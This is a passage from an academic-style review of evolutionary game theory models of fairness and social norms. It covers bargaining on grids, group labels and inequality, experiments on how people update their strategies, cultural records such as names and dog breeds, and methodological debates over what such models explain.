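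In *Reply to critics* (1999), Skyrms defended the replicator equation as a model of imitation. He also argued that the bargaining game applies widely to social exchange and matters at least as much as the Prisoner's Dilemma for a theory of the social contract. That is a reason to study the game, but it doesn't show how often our ancestors played it.

Kitcher also objected that a habit of demanding half is not a concept of justice. The model may explain why a greedy mutant would die out, but not why anyone would resent the mutant's greed. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, takes up the related complaint that modellers don't specify what such simulations explain, and proposes modelling morality in terms of emotions with particular functions. Others have responded by looking for results that hold across games or in more realistic populations. *Explaining the social contract*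 recommends simulating the population structures of our evolutionary ancestors.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms tried one such structure, in which people interact with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 people on a square grid, and each played the ten-slice game, with dimes instead of slices, against eight neighbours. After each round, everyone copied the highest earner nearby, as on Nowak and May's grid.

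Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, and the exceptions all began with fewer than seventeen people demanding 5. It took over after about 16 rounds on average, whereas populations under the replicator equation took about 46 generations to settle. Changing the size of the neighbourhoods made little difference.

To separate the effect of having neighbours from that of the copying rule, Alexander and Skyrms varied both. Under the second rule in the table, people choose among the more successful strategies around them with probabilities proportional to success. Each figure is the share of 10,000 runs that ended in equal division:

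| | Copy the most successful | Copy in proportion to success |
|---|---|---|
| **Same eight neighbours every round** | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| **Eight new strangers every round** | 68.3% | 69.6% |

Keeping the same neighbours matters a great deal here, and the change of rule hardly matters. For example, where a straight border separates a block of 5s from a population of 4s and 6s, a 5 inside the block earns 5 from each of its eight neighbours, or 40. A 6 on the border gets nothing from the three 5s it faces, so it earns at most 5 × 6 = 30, if its other five neighbours all demand 4. The 5s facing it earn 35, and a 4 always earns 32. The border therefore moves outwards as others copy the 5s.

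More extreme demands can advance briefly. A 9 on the border with five neighbours who demand 1 earns 45, so all its neighbours copy it. In the next round, these 9s mostly meet each other and earn little, and the 5s take back the cells they lost and gain others. Alexander and Skyrms also started some populations without any 5s and later allowed occasional random changes of strategy. Once a small cluster of 5s appeared, it grew until it covered the grid.

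This partly answers the objection about correlation. Nobody has to seek out similar people, because copying produces clusters of them. The border calculation even gives the 6 the most favourable neighbours possible while it faces the block. But the model doesn't let people move. A 6 that left the border and found eight neighbours who demand 4 would earn 48, more than any 5 can. Whether bargaining with neighbours favours fair division depends on how freely greedy people can choose where to live or whom to deal with. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that bargaining with neighbours may be closer to early human life than bargaining with strangers, but they give no historical evidence.

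In this model, a strategy's fitness is its success in being copied, and the payoffs are dimes that neighbours can count. The result would be the same if strategies spread by reproduction instead, provided that the most successful neighbour's offspring filled each place. A moderate change in how people value the money would not alter the result either, because a player on the border who demands six dimes could do better than the best-placed players who demand five only if six dimes were worth more than 1.6 times as much as five.

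The result depends on the game. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, observes that neighbours greatly help fairness in divide-the-cake but are largely irrelevant to cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ring example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the border defector earned more than the border cooperator. In divide-the-cake, by contrast, a player demanding 5 next to a single player demanding 6 earns more than that neighbour, so even people who compare themselves only with each other would tend towards the fair demand.

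### When people can see which group someone belongs to

In all these models, people make the same demand of everyone. Suppose instead that a town has two visibly different groups, locals and migrants, and that people can demand different amounts from each group. If every local demands 6 from migrants and every migrant demands 4 from locals, nobody can gain by changing alone. A migrant who asks for 5 gets nothing, and a local who asks for 5 gets one slice less. The reverse arrangement and a 5–5 split are also stable.

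This inequality wastes none of the cake, unlike the 4–6 mixture in a single population, which wasted much of it. Both kinds of people in that mixture averaged 4, whereas locals here get 50% more than migrants from every deal between the groups. Meeting fair-minded people wouldn't tempt a local to demand 5, since that demand can bring at most 5.

Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young showed around 1999 that visible labels with no other significance could lead to such classes in a bargaining model. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later studied how a group's size can put it at a disadvantage. A simplified example, in which people can demand only 4 or 6 from the other group and copy only members of their own, shows how this can happen.

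Suppose migrants are a tenth of the town and people meet at random. Nine tenths of a migrant's meetings are then with locals, but only a tenth of a local's are with migrants. If people respond to their total earnings from meetings with the other group, migrants adapt about nine times as fast as locals. Suppose also that half of each group starts by demanding 6 from the other. Demanding 6 earns 3 on average, less than demanding 4 does, so both groups begin to move towards 4. By the time only a third of migrants still demand 6, about 49 per cent of locals do. From then on, locals earn more by demanding 6, so they move back towards it, and the town ends with locals getting 6 and migrants 4.

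Adapting quickly doesn't always hurt. If fewer than a third of each group demands 6 at the start, demanding 6 has a higher payoff than demanding 4, and migrants usually adopt it first. But if the minority is very small and every starting point counts equally, the larger group ends up with 6 in about two thirds of cases, compared with half when the groups are the same size.

This disadvantage arises if fitness is a person's total gain from dealings with the other group, whether measured in children or monthly earnings. If everyone reconsiders equally often and compares the average gain per meeting, both groups adapt at the same speed and the effect of size disappears. The stability of the 6–4 custom, by contrast, requires only that people prefer more cake to less and that strategies bringing more cake spread. Explaining equal division in a particular society therefore requires evidence about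 whether people could tell groups apart and made different demands of them.

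## How people change their behaviour in experiments and records

Modellers would have less freedom to choose an updating rule if they knew which rules people follow. Experimenters look for those rules by paying people to play the same game many times and recording when they switch strategies. Other researchers use records such as birth registers to estimate how fast a custom spreads, without knowing anyone's payoff.

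Most models assume that people copy whoever earns more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that imitation leaves up to 38 per cent of strategy changes unexplained and that people in recent experiments often responded to what others did instead of what they earned.

### Imitation on a grid

The figure of 38 per cent comes from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010). In this experiment, 400 biology students played the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of 16 on a four-by-four grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each round, a student chose to cooperate with all four or defect against all four, then saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. Two cooperators got 30 cents each, and two defectors got 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector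 got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. In fifteen groups, students kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds, while in the other ten, everyone moved to a random position each round.

At the start, 62 per cent of choices fitted "imitate the best", the rule on Nowak and May's grid. The share that did not fit fell by a relative 4 per cent or so each round, from 38 per cent to about 15 per cent by the end. But with only two options, someone choosing at random will match the best-paid neighbour half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues assumed that for every choice that did not fit the rule, another fitted it by chance. On that assumption, about 76 per cent of the earliest choices were random and 24 per cent were imitation. By the last round, roughly 30 per cent were random and 70 per cent were imitation.

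Some students had no other strategy to copy because all their neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Cooperators in this position still switched 28 per cent of the time (based on only 45 cases) and defectors 25 per cent, far more often than most models assume. Earnings also had some effect. Traulsen and colleagues fitted a Fermi rule with a selection strength of 1.2. If payoffs are in euros, a student would have a 0.77 probability of copying a neighbour who earned one euro more, and a 0.62 probability of copying one who earned 40 cents more.

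Cooperation began at about 70 per cent and declined at much the same pace in groups with fixed neighbours and groups with changing ones. Frequent random switching between strategies breaks up the clusters that protect cooperators on Nowak and May's grid.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed data from the same 400 students and found that the best-paid neighbour was almost always a defector. Anyone who came to prefer defection, for whatever reason, therefore appeared to be imitating that neighbour. To measure this effect, they kept each student's choices and shuffled the students' positions 10,000 times. The real neighbourhoods showed only slightly more apparent imitation than the shuffled ones.

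Average behaviour is a poor guide to the rule people follow. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced the average level of cooperation with a mixture of imitation and random choice, but a model in which people defect except when they choose at random would do almost as well. Modellers still compare their predictions with average behaviour. For example, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses Fermi imitation with mutation to predict how often players will make unsafe choices, and compares the prediction with the average in each version of the experiment. Even a close match would not show that the players imitated anyone.

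### Whether neighbours' earnings matter

In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues compared three experiments on grids. The first row of the table covers Traulsen and colleagues' students who had fixed neighbours.

| Experiment | Players | Neighbours each | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plön** | 240, in 15 groups | 4 | 25 |
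| **Madrid** | 169, in one group | 8 | 47 |
| **Zaragoza** | 625, in one group | 4 | 52 |

In all three experiments, cooperation started between 55 and 70 per cent and fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. Between 63 and 76 per cent of the time, people's choices matched those of the best-paid player nearby, but shuffling the players' positions gave similar figures. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, the original report on the Madrid experiment, simulated imitate-the-best with the same grid and payoffs. In the simulations, cooperation either died out or became almost universal, and never settled at the level seen in the experiment.

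The data fitted "moody conditional cooperation" better. Under this rule, people who have just cooperated are more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours cooperated, while people who have just defected are slightly less likely to cooperate if more of their neighbours did. The rule ignores neighbours' earnings and gives cooperators no advantage from being in a network. Consistent with this, *Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that a second treatment in Zaragoza, an uneven network of 604 people with between 2 and 16 neighbours each, didn't raise cooperation either.

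Everyone in these experiments could see their neighbours' earnings, so the experimenters had to infer from the choices whether anyone used that information. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested this directly by hiding the earnings from some players. They had 144 people play 50 rounds in groups of 16. Five groups saw each neighbour's choice and earnings, and the other four saw only the choice.

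Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings, but individual decisions differed between the two treatments. In Grujić and Lenaerts's fitted model, players who had earned as much as their neighbours switched about 29 per cent of the time in either treatment. Being ten points behind raised this to about 35 per cent when neighbours' earnings were hidden and about 44 per cent when they were visible. Neighbours' earnings therefore influence people who can see them. But some of the switching that looks like imitation happens without that information, because a cooperator who has just earned very little can switch without knowing what the defectors earned. Grujić and Lenaerts add that players may have switched because they were annoyed at being behind, not to copy a successful neighbour.

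They had expected more cooperation because helping cost 1 point and gave each neighbour 5. Under death–birth updating in a large population, cooperation is favoured when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours, which was four here. But for 16 people with four neighbours each, the formula for small populations requires a ratio above 7. The low cooperation is therefore not evidence against death–birth updating, and the records of individual switching are more informative than the totals.

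A person's own earnings may explain the moody pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* proposes that people repeat a choice that met their aspirations and tend to change one that did not. Suppose a student in Traulsen and colleagues' game hopes for 60 cents a round. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 90 cents and keeps cooperating, while one with a single cooperating neighbour earns 30 cents and may defect. A defector among defectors earns 40 cents and may try cooperating, while one with two cooperating neighbours earns 100 cents and keeps defecting. The student's choices would look like moody conditional cooperation, even though the student considered only their own earnings.

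*Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) reached a compatible conclusion by simulating players whose moody habits could change over time. It compared several rules for changing these habits, and only reinforcement learning, in which people learn from their own results, reproduced all the experimental outcomes.

### Who gets copied

In *Imitation* (2003, journal version 2007), Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler studied a market game in which it should matter a great deal whom players copy. Three firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If each produces 30 units, each earns 900. If one raises its output to 40, its own earnings fall to 800, but its two competitors' earnings fall further, to 600 each.

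A competitor who compares earnings within the market sees that the largest producer made the most, and copies it. If everyone does this, output rises to 40 units each, the price falls to zero and nobody earns anything. Someone who compares firms in the same position in other markets sees that producing 40 units earned 800 while producing 30 earned 900, and doesn't copy the larger output. Both follow the rule of copying the highest earner, but the first ends up at 40 and the second at the Nash equilibrium of 30.

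The experiment had 162 participants, 54 in each of three treatments. They played 60 rounds against randomly changing opponents, choosing among five options, labelled a to e, which corresponded to outputs from 20 to 40. The experimenters didn't tell them how the payoffs worked.

| What participants could see | Predicted output | Average output | Choices that copied something seen |
|---|---|---|---|
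| **People in the same role in other markets** | 30 | 30.3 | 58% |
| **Both groups** | 30 to 40 | 31.7 | 73% |
| **Their direct competitors** | 40 | 33.0 | 67% |

The averages were in the predicted order and differed significantly, but output in the last row rose less than a third of the way from 30 to 40. Depending on the treatment, 48 to 59 per cent of choices fitted imitate-the-best, compared with 35 per cent in simulations of random play. About one participant in ten followed it more than 80 per cent of the time. People also copied direct competitors more than they copied people in the same role elsewhere, although copying someone in the same role was safer.

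Larger differences in payoff made people more likely to copy, as proportional imitation requires. Among people who switched, the chance of moving to the best-paid option depended on how far ahead it was, and little on the overall level of earnings. But whether people switched at all depended more on their own payoff than on the best payoff they could see. Their own payoff counted about four times as much when they watched people in the same role. People who earned well tended to keep their current option even if others earned more. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff would therefore slow switching, whereas under proportional imitation it would have no effect.

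In a questionnaire afterwards, about two thirds of participants said their own past payoffs had mattered to them. Some described copying the most successful competitor, and others said they had chosen at random or followed patterns such as a fixed sequence of letters.

### Differences between individuals

An average over such a mixed group may describe hardly anyone in it. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015), 200 people, mostly students, played several games of 20 rounds each in groups of five. Before each decision, a participant could pay to see up to four pieces of information about the other members from the previous round. Most requests were for either the choices of all four other members or the choices and payoffs of two of them.

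Participants played three social games: a social dilemma, a game that rewarded matching others and one that rewarded differing from them. Of the 145 people who asked for information in all three, 69 favoured information about choices every time and 23 favoured information about payoffs every time, even though the incentives changed between games. A month later, 160 of the participants returned, and most still preferred the same kind of information.

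For the second part, the experimenters grouped people by these habits. In the social dilemma, groups that watched choices cooperated considerably more than groups that watched payoffs, although both started with cooperation rates of about 35 per cent. People tended to defect when they saw that defectors had earned more, while those who had cooperated tended to continue when they saw others cooperating.

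People who had defected and then saw others' choices switched to cooperation about 35 per cent of the time, however many others had cooperated, so they weren't conformists in the usual sense. Participants in this game asked for information before only about 36 per cent of their decisions. The information cost money, which probably made them rely more on their own experience than they would in a village where gossip is free.

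Differences in how people learn make field evidence harder to interpret. Van den Berg and colleagues discuss a study of a social dilemma in 14 Indian villages that found neither conformism nor copying of successful people. They point out that its analysis assumed everyone learned in the same way, so it could have missed both villagers who conformed and villagers who copied the successful.

### Mistakes and what they cost

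The long-run predictions about customs depend on whether people make costly mistakes less often, because Bergin and Lipman proved that almost any custom can be selected if mutation rates differ between customs. Traulsen and colleagues' figures for spontaneous switching allow a rough check. If the neighbours don't change, a defector among four defectors loses 40 cents by switching, and a cooperator among four cooperators gains 40 cents. Yet the defectors' switching rate was 25 per cent and the cooperators' was 28 per cent, give or take about seven points. The immediate loss or gain seems to have made little difference. Some of these switches may not have been mistakes, since a defector who starts cooperating may hope that the neighbours will follow.

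Evidence from coordination games is clearer because players have less reason to sacrifice payoff as a signal. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A Behavioral Study of "Noise" in Coordination Games*, found that 96 per cent of decisions in a network experiment were best replies to the neighbours' previous choices. The other 4 per cent were deviations, which were less frequent when they reduced the player's payoff more, as van Damme and Weibull assume in their theory of mistakes. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, also found that most choices in a large coordination game were best replies.

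The level of error matters as well as its pattern. In the group of ten traders, it takes four simultaneous mutations to end the custom of offering credit. At a mutation rate of 4 per cent, this takes about 2,300 periods on average. At 25 per cent it takes between four and five, so neither credit nor cash would last long as a custom. Models that assume vanishingly rare mutations are therefore closer to the conditions of the coordination experiments than to those of the grid.

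### Whether groups cycle

Experiments with Rock–Paper–Scissors test a different prediction, about how a whole population changes over time. At the Nash equilibrium, a third of the players choose each option, whether losses are larger or smaller than wins. Under the replicator equation, the population moves towards that even mixture if wins are larger than losses and away from it if losses are larger.

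In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) had groups of eight people play rock–paper–scissors games in continuous time. Each person played against the whole group at once and could see on a screen which choices currently paid well. When the software made people change their strategy gradually, the group's choices cycled clearly in the predicted direction. When people could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic. When people instead played in separate rounds, all choosing at the same time, there was little or no cycling.

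Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, compared three versions of the game with the same Nash equilibrium, in which each move is played a third of the time. Behaviour was far from this even mixture when the mixture was evolutionarily unstable. These results favour evolutionary models over the Nash prediction, but they don't identify an updating rule, because best response, the Smith rule and the replicator equation all move players from Rock to Paper to Scissors and can produce cycles when losses are large.

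### Names, dogs and words

An experiment lasts an hour or two, while many customs change over decades. *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), a commentary on the student grid experiment, notes that the experiment's finding about neighbours holds only for the time spans an experiment can cover. Records cover longer periods and let researchers measure a behaviour's growth without assigning it a payoff.

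Newberry and Plotkin (2021), in *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, asked whether a first name's growth depends on how common it already is. In their model, the cultural fitness of a name with share p of births is e^{s(p)}, the factor by which it grows before comparison with the average. They estimated s(p) from American records since 1935, which cover 245 million people whose names occurred in at least 1 in 10,000 births.

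Names near the lower limit grew by about 1.4 per cent a year, and names given in more than 1 in 100 births shrank by about 1.6 per cent a year. Records from France, Norway and the Netherlands gave similar curves. In all four countries, names switched from growing to declining at a frequency between 8 and 32 per 10,000 births. Biblical names had higher fitness than other names at every level of popularity.

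These estimates partly avoid the triviality objection. Newberry and Plotkin inferred fitness from the spread of names, but one curve has to fit thousands of names, and the curve from one country could have failed to fit another. The curve also accounts for a pattern they hadn't used to estimate it, which is that the number of names at each level of popularity drops sharply near the point where growth turns into decline.

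The curve describes only a weak average tendency, since a name growing by 1.4 per cent a year takes about 50 years to double its share. Fads are much faster. Registrations of Irish setter puppies with the American Kennel Club rose from about 2,500 in 1961 to over 60,000 in 1974, then fell to about 3,000 by 1986, according to *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution*. The breed was about equally rare in 1961 and 1986, so rarity can't explain why it became popular after 1961. The same study found no sign that a breed's behaviour, health or longevity affected its popularity, so a model that treated good health as the payoff of owning a dog would have predicted the wrong breeds.

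Newberry and Plotkin analysed more than 50 million dog registrations from 1926 to 2005 and found that the rarest breeds grew by 16 per cent a year on average, while the most common slowly declined. They then simulated owners who prefer novelty, so that each new breed has slightly more appeal than the one before. The simulation produced both booms and busts and the same relationship between rarity and growth, even though the simulated owners paid no attention to rarity. Newberry and Plotkin call their curves "effective" frequency dependence because such a curve can summarise how fast behaviours grow even when nobody follows it as a rule.

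The same problem arises in other work on records. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* describes earlier studies that found the popularity of names and breeds consistent with random copying, and later criticism showing that other processes produce the same distributions. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) argues that the rarest variants are critical for telling random copying from a taste for novelty, but the American name estimates leave those variants out. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* describes the same problem for conformism and recommends recording whom each individual observed.

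Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, used records of English to test whether random copying could explain changes in its grammar. They could rule out chance for some changes but not for others. Selection favoured the irregular past tense of some verbs, possibly because rhyming verbs had become more common.

Chess comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, because its records contain both the moves and the results. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* gives each move a fitness coefficient, estimated from what players do, and uses the replicator equation for discrete generations to predict the move's share of the next year's games. The researchers examined whether a move spreads because it is common, because it wins or because famous players use it, and found that the reason varied from move to move.

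### From one game to another

The rule that fits best seems to depend on what people know. Copying was common in the market game, where participants had to discover the payoffs and only a few worked out how they were structured. Schlag recommended proportional imitation for people who know about that little. In coordination games with known payoffs, best replies with occasional mistakes fit much better. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, people respond mainly to their neighbours' choices or their own last result, and somewhat to others' earnings when they can see them. For names and breeds, a measured growth curve is a better starting point than any payoff.

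Some features of a rule carry over to new conditions. Moody conditional cooperation appeared on all three grids, though their sizes and payoffs differed, and students updated in the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. People's preference for watching choices or payoffs persisted across three games and over a month. But the grid experiments all used the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they can't show whether the same rule would predict how people bargain. The numbers carry over less well. Unexplained switching was around 25 per cent on the grid and 4 per cent in a coordination game. Someone modelling fair division could reasonably assume a mixture of learners, but would have to study bargaining itself to measure how often people err and whose results they look at.

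## What defenders say the models explain

A modeller who had studied how people bargain would still face Alexander's question of what the model then adds. The question is part of a wider charge of explanatory irrelevance:

1. A model of a norm might explain how the norm arose or why it persists.
2. How a norm arose is a matter of history. If a model shows several ways in which handshakes could have replaced bows, only records can show which of them happened.
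3. Anyone can see from the present and the past that a norm persists, without using a model.
4. A model's account of either matter is credible only if there is independent evidence for its updating rule and starting point.
5. The explanation therefore comes from that evidence, and the evolutionary model is irrelevant to it.

Step 3 overlooks that records can show that a town has used cash for a century without showing what would end the custom. In the trading game, if traders respond to average payoffs, the town would return to cash after a tenth of them tried credit, but not after two thirds did.

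Step 5 leaves out the calculation, because someone who knew every relevant fact about the town of locals and migrants would still have to work out that the smaller group ends up with less. Alexander also accepts that a model can rule out some histories. If a town that started with 45 per cent cash ended up offering credit, its traders can't have been doing all three of the things the model assumes, which are playing that game, meeting at random and responding to average payoffs. The argument is much stronger against a model whose author has no evidence for the updating rule.

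### Possible explanation

Some defenders claim only that a model shows how a norm could have arisen among people of limited rationality. Alexander replies that showing something is possible is most interesting when we don't know whether it is. We already know that people can share equally, because they do.

However, we can know that a pattern is possible without knowing that particular conditions are enough to produce it. Biologists knew that animals hold back in fights long before Maynard Smith and Price showed that an advantage to the individual could be enough to explain it. Similarly, everyone knows that some groups get less than others, but it is less obvious that this can happen without prejudice or differences in ability, when one group is smaller and people can see only who belongs to which group. Anyone who accepts the model can no longer infer prejudice from the inequality alone.

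Such a result refutes a bad argument for one explanation, but it doesn't show that another explanation is correct. The town's migrants may still get less because of prejudice. Modellers therefore still have to meet Alexander's demand that they connect the possible process to the actual one.

### Testing a result under other assumptions

Robustness analysis means changing a model's assumptions, singly or together, and recording which results still hold. For example, if the pressure of a gas stays the same when a modeller changes the shape of its container but not the volume or temperature, the shape doesn't matter. In an evolutionary model, the modeller would vary the updating rule, the payoffs, the pattern of meetings and the starting shares. A result that holds under all these changes doesn't depend on an exact description of the population.

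But models that share a false assumption can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality*, Levy makes this objection to the models of fair division, which all assume "success learning", in which people adopt whatever brings them a larger payoff. People also learn from particular sources, such as parents and leaders, and adopt behaviour because it is common. Levy cites evidence that parents are central to how children learn moral norms and that people in traditional communities watch their elders especially closely. As far as Levy knew when he wrote, nobody had tested whether equal division would still evolve under these other kinds of learning.

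A simple calculation suggests that equal division would evolve much less often if people just adopted the most common demand. If every starting mixture of the eleven demands is equally likely, each demand wins equally often, so equal division evolves from about 9 per cent of starting points instead of 62 per cent.

Even a partial preference for common behaviour can keep a wasteful demand in place. Suppose a demand's growth depends on the slices it earns plus w times its share of the population. If everyone demands 4, a newcomer who demands 6 gets it, and under success learning that demand would spread. But if w is greater than 2, 4 + w is more than 6, so everyone goes on demanding 4 and wasting a fifth of the cake. Correlation can't help the fair demand here, because a person who demands 5 already gets it from everybody. Skyrms's result survived several changes in how cake affects growth,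 but in each of them, earning more cake still made a demand spread.

Modellers can reply that they have to start with something simple. Levy agrees, but says they should then be less optimistic about having explained anything. He distinguishes "target-oriented" progress, which adds causes that operate in the real world, from "internal" progress, which adds detail to the original picture. He counts the move from Skyrms's fixed level of correlation to neighbours on a grid as internal progress. The newer models look more realistic, but they explore the same assumption about learning.

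### Which results need the replicator equation

Modellers can also report which assumptions each result requires, as Topaz (2026) does for a three-strategy model in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*. "Defenders" oppose attacks on democratic institutions, "disruptors" carry them out, and a "non-punishing public" tolerates the disruptors but penalises anyone who confronts them. Defenders beat disruptors when only those two are present. In one version of the model, the non-punishing public beats defenders but loses to disruptors, as in Rock–Paper–Scissors.

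Every payoff-monotone rule gives the same direction of change between any two strategies and the same mixture at which all three strategies earn equal payoffs. Topaz establishes the long-run results only for the replicator equation.

Suppose that in each pair of strategies, a rare winner earns 1 more than the majority, and a rare loser earns 1.2 less. Under the replicator equation, the strategies take turns dominating the population, and the swings grow more extreme. Each period of dominance eventually lasts about 1.7 times (1.2³) as long as that strategy's previous one.

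Under the imitative logit rule, a rare winner grows at a rate of e − 1, or 1.72, and a rare loser shrinks at 1 − e^(−1.2), or 0.70. The strategies still replace each other in the same order, and the even mixture is still unstable. But rare strategies now recover faster than they declined, so the swings stop growing and the population settles into a repeating cycle. It is therefore safer to claim that disruption returns than that each episode will last longer than the one before.

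In Topaz's other version, disruptors and the non-punishing public can coexist, and the payoffs determine whether defenders can return. Suppose the population is 60 per cent non-punishing public and 40 per cent disruptors, with both types earning 0.6. A defender earns 2 against a disruptor and −1 against a member of the non-punishing public, so its average payoff is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. Rare defenders will therefore decline under any payoff-monotone rule, although they would beat disruptors in a direct contest.

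### Choosing a game to represent fairness

A result may also depend on the game, as Kitcher objected in the case of divide-the-cake. Ernst answers that modellers should first decide which games can represent fairness, a term he uses broadly to cover justice, cooperation and altruism. He suggests three criteria:

- The game has an unfair outcome that remains possible after players repeatedly rule out dominated strategies.
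- It has a different, fair outcome, which may or may not remain possible.
- The fair outcome is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and divide-the-cake all qualify. If a mechanism promoted the fair outcome in every such game, the choice of game would matter less.

The criteria don't identify the fair outcome. A 9–1 split of a good is Pareto-efficient, since the person with one slice can gain only if the other loses, yet Ernst writes that an even split is the only efficient division. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so every outcome is efficient and none can be ruled out. Ernst says the game fails to qualify, but it fails only because nobody would call any of its outcomes fair, and the criteria don't provide that judgment.

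Ernst's proposal still suggests a useful test. Correlation is the most promising general mechanism, and the table gives the level of correlation above which a few fair or cooperative people can spread under the replicator equation.

| Game | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| **Divide-the-cake**, against any of the four unequal mixtures | 0.17 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma**, where helping costs 1 and gives the partner 5 | 0.20 |
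| **Stag hunt**, where two stag hunters get 2.5 each and a hare hunter gets 1 | 0.40 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma**, where helping costs 1 and gives the partner 2 | 0.50 |
| **Trading game**, credit among cash users | 0.75 |

Correlation helps in every row, but the amount that secures fair division would leave the other four rows unchanged. Other mechanisms are less general. Ernst notes that dividing a population into partly isolated groups can promote fairness in divide-the-cake and cooperation in the stag hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a single defector who moves into a cooperative group can destroy its cooperation.

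A literature can also look more robust than it is if researchers publish only their successes. In a 2023 blog post on the study of cooperation, Holme has one of two imaginary speakers complain that findings about what fails to promote cooperation go unpublished. If modellers tried a mechanism in twenty games and published only the eight in which it worked, readers wouldn't know about the twelve failures. The same speaker says that theory and experiment don't inform each other as they should, and that payoffs have had no clear link to the spread of behaviour since prehistoric times. The other speaker answers that even a wrong theory is a starting point and that an explanation has to be simple enough to understand. Holme reports having argued both sides. The complaint about payoffs is too sweeping, since people in experiments do respond to earnings they can see, but the concern about unpublished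 failures applies to any count of models that agree.

### How a population reaches a stable outcome

Many modellers look only for stable outcomes, partly because these depend less on the updating rule. Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that this can be misleading, since populations may seldom reach a particular stable outcome.

Defenders' main examples are signalling games. In the simplest kind, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969, a sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn 1 if the act suits the state and nothing otherwise. The only evolutionarily stable strategies are perfect codes, with a different signal for each state, but this does not guarantee that perfect communication will evolve, even though both parties would benefit from it.

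Under the replicator equation, almost every starting point leads to perfect communication if there are two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. With three of each, about 5 per cent of starting points lead to partial communication. For example, senders may use signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and use signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. Receivers guess between the first two acts when they get signal 1, and otherwise choose the third act. They succeed two thirds of the time. A sender who used signal 2 for state 2 would lead the receiver to choose the third act, so nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

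Communication can fail even with two states if one is much more common. When one state occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver who ignores all signals and always prepares for that state is right 90 per cent of the time. Senders then have no reason to distinguish the states, and receivers have no reason to start listening. The result also depends on who interacts with whom. In Zollman's simulations of people signalling to neighbours on a grid, every run ended with two codes in use side by side, a mixture that is not an evolutionarily stable strategy either.

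The second example is Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a chick begs its parent for food. If begging reduces a chick's chance of survival enough, only a hungry chick benefits from it, and in some cases honest begging is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. Yet Huttegger and Zollman report that in some of these cases fewer than 20 per cent of starting points lead to honest begging, while most lead to a state where begging conveys nothing. When parents ignore begging, a chick that begs lowers its chance of survival and gains nothing, and parents have no reason to respond to an uninformative signal. The harm from begging can therefore make honest begging stable, but it is not enough to explain how honest begging evolved.

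Huttegger and Zollman regard the study of stable outcomes as a good first step and recommend using it together with models of how populations change. Divide-the-cake shows the need for both, since many populations never reach its one stable demand. The drawback is that a claim about how a population reaches an outcome needs a specific updating rule and some reason to think particular starting points are likely.

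### What modellers are trying to do

People disagree about these models partly because they use them for different purposes. Grüne-Yanoff found that biologists mostly tied their models to particular animals. In 1971 Robert Trivers used the Prisoner's Dilemma to think about fish that let smaller fish clean them. He listed conditions that would have to hold, including that cleaners live long enough for the same host to use them repeatedly. Richard Dawkins wrote in 1976 that biologists knew too little to put realistic numbers into such models, but by 1989 he could cite measurements from digger wasps.

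Economists more often explored what follows from an idea. One example is a game in which the first player chooses T or B and the second chooses L or R:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **B** | 5, 1 | 2, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the first player's reproductive success. T is better for the first player whatever the second player does, so the second player chooses R and both get 4. But if the first player's preferences make them choose B regardless, and the second player knows this, the second player chooses L and the first gets 5. Preferences that misrepresent a person's interests can therefore improve that person's reproductive success. This is a discovery about the logic of commitment and needs no data, but it isn't evidence that anyone's preferences evolved this way. Grüne-Yanoff found that economists rarely looked for such evidence.

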